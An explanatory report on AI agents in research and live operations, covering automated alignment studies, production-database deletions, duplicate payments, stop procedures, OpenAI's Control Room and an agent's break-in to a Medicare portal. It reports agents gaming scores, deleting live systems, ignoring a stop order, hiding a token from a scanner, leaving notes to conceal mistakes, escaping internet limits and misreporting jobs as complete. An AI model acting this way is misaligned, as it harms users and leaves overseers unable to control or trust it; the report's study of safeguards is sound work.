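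The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. They objected that the data and experiments were poorly justified, the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, the work contributed nothing original and the writing was hard to understand. For instance, the reviewer of the study of tables called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after the few it tried had failed.

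The logs show how the work went wrong. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. In the agents' own review rounds, AI reviewers never accepted a draft and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both left more than half their model budget unspent.

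Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Helper agents misstated results five times, but the lead agent caught each mistake. A check for honest reporting would therefore have passed two papers that experts considered poor research.

Two cases are little evidence of how often agents fail. If agents could answer half of all such questions, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only success rates above about 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon become self-accelerating. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

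The cases are better evidence of how agents fail, because the same problems appeared in both. The problems largely recurred when the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, so a fault in the first harness is a less likely explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol did use a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes to data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may choose better experiments.

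### Research problems that come with a score

Anthropic has reported much better results in two studies of alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In both studies, the researchers chose problems that software could score.

In the April 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model using only the error-prone judgements of a weaker one. This mirrors the problem people would face in supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models a training method closes:

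share of gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's judgements, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the method has recovered half the gap between W and C. Researchers can calculate this only because they have the correct answers, which they kept on a separate server.

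Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel then recovered 0.97 in five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000. The human baseline comes from tuning known methods, so it doesn't show what people could have invented in 800 hours.

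The gains carried over only partly to new datasets and a larger model. The team applied two of the agents' ideas to new datasets. The best idea worked on both mathematics and computer code, but the other worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the strong ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model. They had tried only one simple way of doing so.

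The agents also exploited the scoring. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. Others trained from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best. The researchers, none of whom had predicted these tricks, recommend testing agents' ideas on datasets that were not used in the search.

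*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) made such tests part of its design. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each kind, a method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five public benchmarks, so it scored zero if any one benchmark showed no improvement. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

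The agents reduced all ten failures. On another benchmark, which the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model in every case. The improvements also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of a separate test in which software held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. That conversation test is the strongest evidence, because the researchers did not use it to choose the methods. They have not shown that the improvements last through heavy further training, and they checked only a few general abilities.

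For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good and differed only by noise, the highest score would on average have been about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

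The study used two safeguards that an ordinary analysis could also use. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change once the results arrived. A separate model compared that paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed. Even so, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, which is another example of the problem of many attempts.

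Both studies come from the company that sells the model, and both concern problems that people had already made measurable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such measures, and that when results are hard to judge, people and agents may overlook the same errors and become falsely confident. The rejected NeurIPS papers partly support this view, since adding caveats did not fix their weak experiments.

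### Mathematical proofs that software can check

Some mathematics can be checked much more firmly than any experiment. Once a mathematician or a model has written out every step of a proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an unreleased model, each solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript with Lean versions of all ten proofs. The Lean files contain no "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step.

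A reader who trusts Lean does not have to check the 249 pages line by line. But Lean can't check whether the proven statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. A slightly wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the proof of the easy one will still pass. So a specialist still needs to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof, and judge whether the result is new.

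On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, but people have to check the rest. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version could contain errors. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already noted that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. At an assumed two days each, one mathematician would need more than six years to read all 722. A manuscript without a Lean proof is best treated as an unverified claim until a specialist in its field has checked it.

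Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each of the ten August results but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. That omission would be serious for a statistical result, but failed attempts do not affect whether a proof is valid. They do add to the cost of each proof. If one problem in ten yielded a proof at $2,000 per attempt, each proof would cost $20,000.

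### How to check an agent's analysis

The owner of the shop has no proof checker, so most of her protection comes from decisions she makes before the agent sees the data. She should write down the question, the main analysis and the rules for exclusions, missing values and refunds, and save them where the agent can't edit them. For the free-delivery question, the plan might specify the money kept per customer after refunds, including customers who bought nothing. A clear plan can narrow the range of answers considerably. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the referee data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Writing a plan takes an hour or two and requires somebody who understands the data. If the data contain surprises, the agent can propose a change, as long as the report gives both the planned result and the new one.

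She should also keep part of the data, such as a random half of the customers, where the agent's account cannot reach it. The agent explores the rest and chooses one finding, which somebody then tests once on the withheld half. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tries followed by one such test give a false positive only about 3% of the time (64% × 5%). Repeated tests on the withheld half would weaken this protection, as the agents' unlimited submissions did in Anthropic's April study. However, estimates from half the data are about 1.4 times as uncertain, which may be too uncertain for a small shop. It could instead repeat the offer with new customers.

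The harness should log every analysis the agent runs, including those it abandons, because the agent's summary may leave out the failures. The owner can then check how many versions the agent tried and how many agreed with the one it reported. Storing the log costs almost nothing, but somebody has to decide which changes count as a separate attempt, such as dropping a group of customers, and which are only corrections, such as fixing a misspelt column name.

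As with code, somebody should rerun the finished work in a clean environment, starting from the raw files to reveal any edits made to the data by hand. Recording the row count and a total after each step would also show where 1,550 customers disappeared, or where one order added $9,999. The rerun takes little effort, but it will repeat a bad decision without revealing it.

Those decisions need a person who knows the subject. The agent can list each choice that affected the result, with the number of rows involved and the answer under the main alternative, so the specialist reads two pages instead of two thousand lines of code. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 analysis choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents fell outside the fixed list of categories, so a standard checklist is not enough and the specialist should also look at some raw records. Someone who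 has worked at the shop for years would probably recognise 9,999 at once, and would ask about the refunds.

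## Letting agents change live systems

Companies now let agents release code, change servers and networks, migrate databases (change how their data is structured) and respond to alerts. A wrong command on a live system can affect every customer within seconds, unlike a wrong figure in an analysis, which does no harm until somebody uses it. Some mistakes on live systems are also much harder to undo than others.

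| Work | A possible fault | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing code | Every visitor gets a page that crashes | Switch back to the old version, often within minutes |
| Changing servers and networks | A whole service disappears | Rebuild it from a written description and restore its data from a backup |
| Migrating a database | The new structure drops a column that still held data | Restore a backup, which loses whatever customers have entered since |
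| Responding to an alert | A restart interrupts hundreds of payments | Find out, one by one, which payments went through |

A live system also changes while the agent works. If a company makes 200 changes a month at random times, an average of 1.7 will happen during a six-hour run, and at least one will happen in about 81% of such runs. An agent that checked a setting at noon may still rely on the old value at five, after a colleague has changed it.

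### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that one system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Customers use the system to explore the cost of their AWS services. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

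Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which was normally required. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A day after the report, Amazon published a rebuttal in which it blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about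 it. In the rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

The two sides also disagreed about an earlier incident, which three employees linked to the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident did happen, but elsewhere within Amazon.

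The accounts of the December outage are mostly consistent. The role allowed the deletion and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to make it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same, but an engineer might not have chosen to. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

Both explanations support Amazon's next step, requiring peer review for production access. Amazon also trained staff. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents. A colleague who approves without reading, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did, would add little protection.

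Having a person between an AI tool and a live system is not enough if that person has only the information the tool provides. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI, and that in this case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says AI-written code caused none of the outages, and denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by two news organisations had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Whichever account is right, an approver should see the current state of the system as well as the agent's explanation.

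### A production database used as scratch space

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website about ten minutes into a session. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

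The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command in Prisma, the database software whose approval prompts came up earlier. Programmers use "diff" to mean a comparison, so the command looks harmless. But to make the comparison, Prisma needed a shadow database, a disposable one in which it replays all past changes to work out what the real database should look like. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the production database.

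Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and the settings for 21 comparison pages. Prisma then began to rebuild the tables from an outdated folder of past changes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the folder had no record of them. The agent then stopped, checked and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

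Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content. A business that takes orders every day could have lost much more, because orders placed after the last backup might not be recorded anywhere else.

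Agents can make the same kind of mistake with servers and networks. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes infrastructure from a written description. He forgot to upload the state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. He then asked the agent to identify the duplicates and uploaded the state file, which also covered a second, established site. To start again cleanly, the agent issued a "destroy" command, which deleted both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive steps himself.

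In both cases the agent relied on a description that did not match the live system. Software can check for some mismatches before it changes anything. Madden writes that Prisma 8, the company's newer version, has no shadow database and stores a marker of each database's current structure in that database. Each migration names the structure it starts from and will not run if the marker differs. This would stop a migration if a colleague had changed the structure since it was planned. But Madden, who is promoting the product, concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from connecting to the database directly.

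### When a customer pays twice

An agent can also do damage by repeating a correct action. Suppose the online shop's agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $80, and the request times out. The request may never have reached the service, or the service may have charged the customer and its reply got lost. The agent can't tell from the timeout which happened. Trying again could charge the customer $160 in total, but not trying again could leave the shop unpaid.

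The harness can prevent the second charge in the same way as after a restart, by giving the charge a unique request identifier, called an idempotency key. The payment service saves the key with the result of the charge. When the agent tries again with the same key, the service returns the saved result without charging again. If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and makes the charge. The retry must reuse the original key, because the service would treat a request with a new key as a new charge.

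*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents cause duplicates and what prevents them. Li, who works at Microsoft, built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and gave agents routine jobs such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team. The test software caused one of 12 faults at a chosen request, then compared the agent's task with a hidden record of what the services had done. The study covers 25,930 runs by nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a minimal harness and three that developers use.

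When a service completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But the six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way when they stopped waiting. The agent typically looked for the action, found no trace of it and sent the request again, and then the first request arrived. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

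Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. A request that will never arrive and one that will arrive in two hours look the same for two hours. An agent that always completes the job when a request is lost must at some point send it again, and if the original was only delayed and arrives later, both will take effect. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced the right result in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average. When the harness attached identifiers automatically, 94% of runs produced the right result, and the average time fell to a minute and a half.

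In another part of the study, Li let every service accept identifiers, left the choice of using them to four of the models, and changed nothing else:

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with identifiers available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was lost after the action took effect | 9% | 4% |
| The service reported an error but had acted | 21% | 6% |
| The request arrived after the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
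| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used the identifiers in 98% of the runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without an identifier or invented a new one for the retry, so it is safer for the harness to assign the identifiers. A harness should not quietly retry failed requests that have no identifier. When Li added such automatic retries, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%.

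These percentages don't show how often customers pay twice, because Li caused the faults deliberately. Runs without a fault produced no duplicates. If one charge in 10,000 were still on its way at the timeout, a 56% duplicate rate would mean roughly one double charge in 18,000. Li's tasks also told agents to do everything exactly once, so the rates might be higher with ordinary instructions. Without that instruction, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models tested.

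Agents reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate, so the shop has to compare the payment service's records with its orders. If the service doesn't accept identifiers, the shop can't add them, and the agent should leave an uncertain payment to a person who can ask the provider. This delays the order but avoids a second charge.

### Releasing a change in stages

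Identifiers don't help when the change itself is wrong. A company can then limit the harm by exposing few users to the change at first and keeping the old version ready. Suppose an agent has rewritten the shop's checkout page and the code has passed review:

1. The agent shows what it plans to add, alter and delete, on which system, and how to undo it.
2. Someone other than the person who requested the change approves that exact plan. If the plan or the system changes before the release, the approval no longer counts.
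3. The release software sends 5% of visitors to the new page.
4. For a fixed period, it compares errors, loading times and completed orders on the two pages.
5. If the results stay within limits that the team set beforehand, the software sends more visitors to the new page. Otherwise, it returns everyone to the old one.

Ordinary software should run the last three steps, because an agent may explain away a bad result, just as data agents often reported numbers that had failed a check.

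To see what this is worth, suppose the company makes 200 changes a month, 1% of them are bad, and each bad one causes 15 minutes of outage for everybody:

200 × 1% × 15 minutes = 30 minutes a month

A target of 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so the company meets it. If agents triple the number of changes, as pull requests tripled at the company that He and colleagues studied, the outages add up to 90 minutes and the company misses its target by a wide margin. Fewer bad changes would help, but so would exposing fewer people to each one. With 200 changes, each tried on 5% of traffic first:

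30 minutes × 5% = 1.5 user-weighted minutes a month

User-weighted minutes are the length of an outage multiplied by the share of users it affects, so a 20-minute outage for 5% of users counts as one. Even with 600 changes, the total would be only 4.5 user-weighted minutes.

This assumes that every fault shows up while only 5% of users have the new version. If one fault in five appears only after the full release, the total for 200 changes is:

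30 × (80% × 5% + 20%) = 7.2 user-weighted minutes

A trial is most likely to miss rare faults. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and the new page handles about 100 of them, a fault that spoils one order in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in a day's trial. A small shop may have to run the trial for weeks to catch it, and every later change to the same page has to wait or be included in the trial.

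Going back to the old page doesn't recall emails or reverse wrong charges. It may not repair data either, because both pages usually share one database. A team can split a migration into steps that keep the old data usable. To change how it stores addresses, the shop could add a new column, have the software write every address to both columns, and gradually switch to reading the new one. It would delete the old column only weeks later. Until then, the shop could go back without losing addresses, but it would have to maintain extra code and store the data twice.

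Approvals also take time. At ten minutes each, 200 approvals a month would take 33 hours. A company can require a person's approval only for changes that are hard to undo, and check the rest with automatic tests and the 5% trial. Prisma 8 supports this by labelling each step of a migration, so that a release system can hold back any step marked "destructive". In an unattended run, its command for updating a development database will not destroy data, and it lists the steps that would. An approval then covers only those steps, whereas older options allowed any data loss.

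### Agents as first responders

Alerts leave less time for this procedure, because users may already be without service. Engineers traditionally take turns being on call, when an alert can wake them at any hour to deal with a fault. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should now answer alerts first.

Tane argues that teams set their alerts to ignore small signs of trouble, such as a slight slowdown or a queue a little longer than usual, because they don't want to wake an engineer for them. If an agent can investigate at almost no cost, a team can run thousands of checks instead of the fifty it runs now and catch problems earlier. In Tane's design, the agent dismisses false alarms and explains why, investigates the real ones, and either fixes the fault or opens a pull request with the evidence. It wakes an engineer only when it can't solve the problem. Tane adds that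 because agents already write much of the code, a company can release more only as fast as people can work out what broke.

Tane is also building a company, polylane, on this idea. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, accepts in a reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, that agents will fix many faults. Hochstein treats an on-call agent as an automatic control system. Such a system has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to understand when something unexpected happens. Hochstein links this to the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, to which automation contributed.

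Hochstein is most worried about an agent that doesn't recognise that a fault is beyond it. The agent tries a repair, makes things worse, and tries again. People who then join have to understand both the original fault, which was already difficult, and everything the agent has changed. They may also have to contend with agents that keep applying failed repairs. He thinks better models might not help, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a colleague's. He cites OpenAI agents that pursued their goals in unexpected ways and caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

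The dispute depends largely on whether agents call for help when they should. Neither writer offers measurements, but Li's experiment does. When a service gave the strongest models no way to check whether an action had taken effect, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs with certain faults. When a check existed but could miss a recent or late action, they usually relied on it and caused more duplicates than when they had no check. This suggests that agents ask for help when evidence is obviously missing but are much less reliable when it is misleading. Difficult outages often involve misleading evidence, so the result supports Hochstein's concern, although Li's tasks were not outages.

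How much a failed repair costs also matters. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up and fix a fault, and an agent needs five minutes to try. If the agent calls the engineer only after failing, the expected outage is:

5 + (1 − p) × 20 minutes

The agent shortens the average outage if p, its chance of success, is above 25%. But if a failed repair adds 40 minutes to the engineer's work, raising it from 20 minutes to 60, p has to be above 75%. Calling the engineer when the agent starts would save five minutes after a failure, but it would also wake the engineer for every alert, which Tane wants to avoid.

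After investigating a fault, an agent can more safely open a pull request than repair the live system directly, because a person can reject the pull request. But if the fault happens at night, someone has to wake up to review it, or the fault lasts until morning. For repairs that can't wait, a company could let the agent choose from a short list of reversible actions, such as returning to the previous version, and have it call a person after one failed attempt. The list won't cover unusual faults, but a person should be involved in those anyway.

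There is still little published evidence from real on-call work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how Claude responds first when the company's automatic building and testing of code fails. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service were not running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. The engineer would previously have expected such a problem to take about an hour. This is one self-reported success, and missing tests do not interrupt service to customers. OpenAI's reported 79% unaided success rate in monitoring training runs is broader evidence, but it also comes from internal work.

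A company can collect its own evidence at little risk. Tane suggests choosing the noisiest alert and giving an agent read-only access to the logs, measurements and release history. For two weeks, the agent posts its diagnosis before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often its engineers reach a different conclusion. Using the noisiest alert makes this test too easy, because if nearly every alarm is false, an agent that always answered "false alarm" would agree with the engineers almost every time. The team should therefore also test the agent on past outages with known causes, using enough of them to reveal occasional errors. An agent that misdiagnoses one fault in ten still has about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right.

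LeadDev similarly recommends that agents first see what the engineers see without applying fixes, and then share decisions with people. It also proposes separate software that checks each plan against fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting databases, and stops or modifies any plan that breaks one. These rules guard against known disasters even when the agent has misread the fault, but they can't rule out a harmful combination of permitted repairs. People who join an incident therefore need a list of everything the agent has changed and a way to suspend its permission to change more.

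## Stopping a run, repairing damage and reporting it

Telling an agent to stop does not suspend its permission to change things. The message only adds text to the agent's context window, and it may have no effect. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. Even an agent that obeys may have started processes that keep running without it.

Suppose the online shop's agent spends an evening on failed refunds. It has started two helper agents and a job that retries the refunds every hour, and it holds a payment token valid until noon the next day. At 11 p.m. the developer sees that some customers have received money for the wrong orders. She types "stop", the agent replies that it has stopped, and she goes to bed. The helpers have their own contexts and never receive her message. The hourly job is an ordinary program that runs without a model, so by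 8 a.m. it has sent nine more batches of refunds.

### The order of work

A safer procedure cuts the agent off first and asks it questions last:

1. Halt the model's output from outside the conversation, for example by disabling the key with which the harness calls the model. Neither the agent nor its helpers can then choose another action.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services that issued them.
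3. End whatever is still running, including scheduled jobs, background programs and rented machines.
4. Copy the harness's log, the services' logs and the agent's disk to an account the agent can't reach.
5. Find out what changed, by comparing the present state with a backup from before the run and reading the services' logs.
6. Restore what can be restored.
7. Ask the agent for its account.

Revoking credentials comes before searching for leftover processes because it also stops undiscovered processes from using those credentials. If the developer cancels the payment token at 11 p.m., the hourly job can't send any more refunds, even if she doesn't know the job exists. She also has to cancel any tokens the agent found or created. PocketOS's agent, for example, used a token from an unrelated file. Searching the run's text for keys may miss some. OpenAI reports that its long-running model,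 whose use it later paused, split a token into two disguised fragments to get it past a scanner. The services' own logs are a better way to find the tokens if they record which one was used for each request.

Revoking a credential cuts off every other program that uses it, which is another reason to give the agent its own. Revocation may also take effect slowly, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date and will accept a revoked token until it expires.

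The order should change when damage is already under way. In the September case of the 48,218 deleted files, the clean-up script kept running without the model once it had started, so only ending the script would have saved the remaining files. Stopping can also do harm. If an agent is stopped halfway through converting a table of orders, somebody has to finish or reverse the conversion before the shop can use the table, even if the alarm was false.

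Restoring a disk overwrites the evidence of what happened to it, so the company should copy the record first, even if customers are waiting. If it is in a hurry, it can restore to a new machine and keep the old one disconnected, which requires a second machine for a few days. The backup should date from before the agent's first wrong action, because a later one could also contain the scheduled job and start it again. Returning to an earlier release restores the old code but doesn't reverse the wrong refunds, which the developer has to trace through the payment service's records.

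The agent's account comes last because it is only a lead, which the developer has to check against the log. It may name a file or a service that nobody has thought to examine. But it may also be a plausible guess, particularly if compaction has removed the relevant part of the run from the agent's context. The agent's notes may be misleading too. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for itself during training to conceal mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked". The developer should question the agent in a session without tools, so that it can't start repairing things while it answers.

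### OpenAI's 35-second stop

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets a unique number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a researcher or a monitoring program has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses every further request from that job. OpenAI says a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

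This design doesn't require the agent, or the program that started it, to obey. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program may keep running after the order, but it gets no more output from the model. Control Room therefore carries out only the first step of the recovery. It also covers only research, since OpenAI has other ways to take down models that serve customers. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests, so a fault in the safety system can halt research that has nothing wrong with it.

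The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. Before that, somebody or something has to notice the problem and decide to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the company's targets for both. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. If each stage took the full time:

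30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

If an hour passed before someone ordered a stop, an agent that acted every ten seconds would complete around 360 actions before the order and three or four more during the 35-second technical stop. The wait can be much shorter because the monitor is itself a model and can trigger a stop without a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

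An incident in September shows how a run can continue long after an alert. A research model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. OpenAI says this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. The company had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier, so either the rule did not apply to this run or people did not follow it. Control Room fixes the automatic stop that failed. It helps with the confusion only indirectly, because people hesitate less when they can stop one job without stopping the others.

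OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the training halt lasted at most 11 days. The models now train without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

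OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape these barriers. This tests whether the barriers hold, but not how fast people respond when they fail. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has ended a job or how many of those jobs were harmless.

### Drills for groups of agents

A company can test in advance whether it can stop its agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Agents should get no access to real systems until they have passed the drill. It has to cover agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does.

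The online shop's developer could set up a lead agent, two helpers and an hourly job on a copy of the shop, then order a stop partway through the work. She would note the time of the last request in each service's log, try the old tokens herself and leave the copy running overnight to see whether anything starts running again. This might take her half a day, and she would have to repeat the test whenever the harness or the agents' access changed.

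The proposal includes no results from any such drill, and a pass would be only limited evidence that the stop works. Ten successful drills in a row are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a stop that fails about one time in four. A drill may also miss things that agents left running in places nobody thought to check. A failed drill is more informative because it identifies a particular token or job that remained active.

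### The Medicare portal

A fast stop or a drill doesn't help if the run ended before anyone noticed the problem. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

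ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent also contacted three other government websites, and Australian officials described that contact as authorised access to public information. However, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to "websites", in the plural.

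OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. It found the case only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of "billions" of earlier runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, so the weakness stayed open for 89 days after the break-in. For most of that time, nobody knew about it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

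The attack on Hugging Face, which arose in a security test with reduced safeguards, was discovered sooner, but still too late to stop it. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important.

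Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A full account saves the recipient work, but Services Australia needed only the portal's name and the method of entry to begin checking, and it confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. An early notice may contain errors, but that is much better than leaving a known weakness open for a month.

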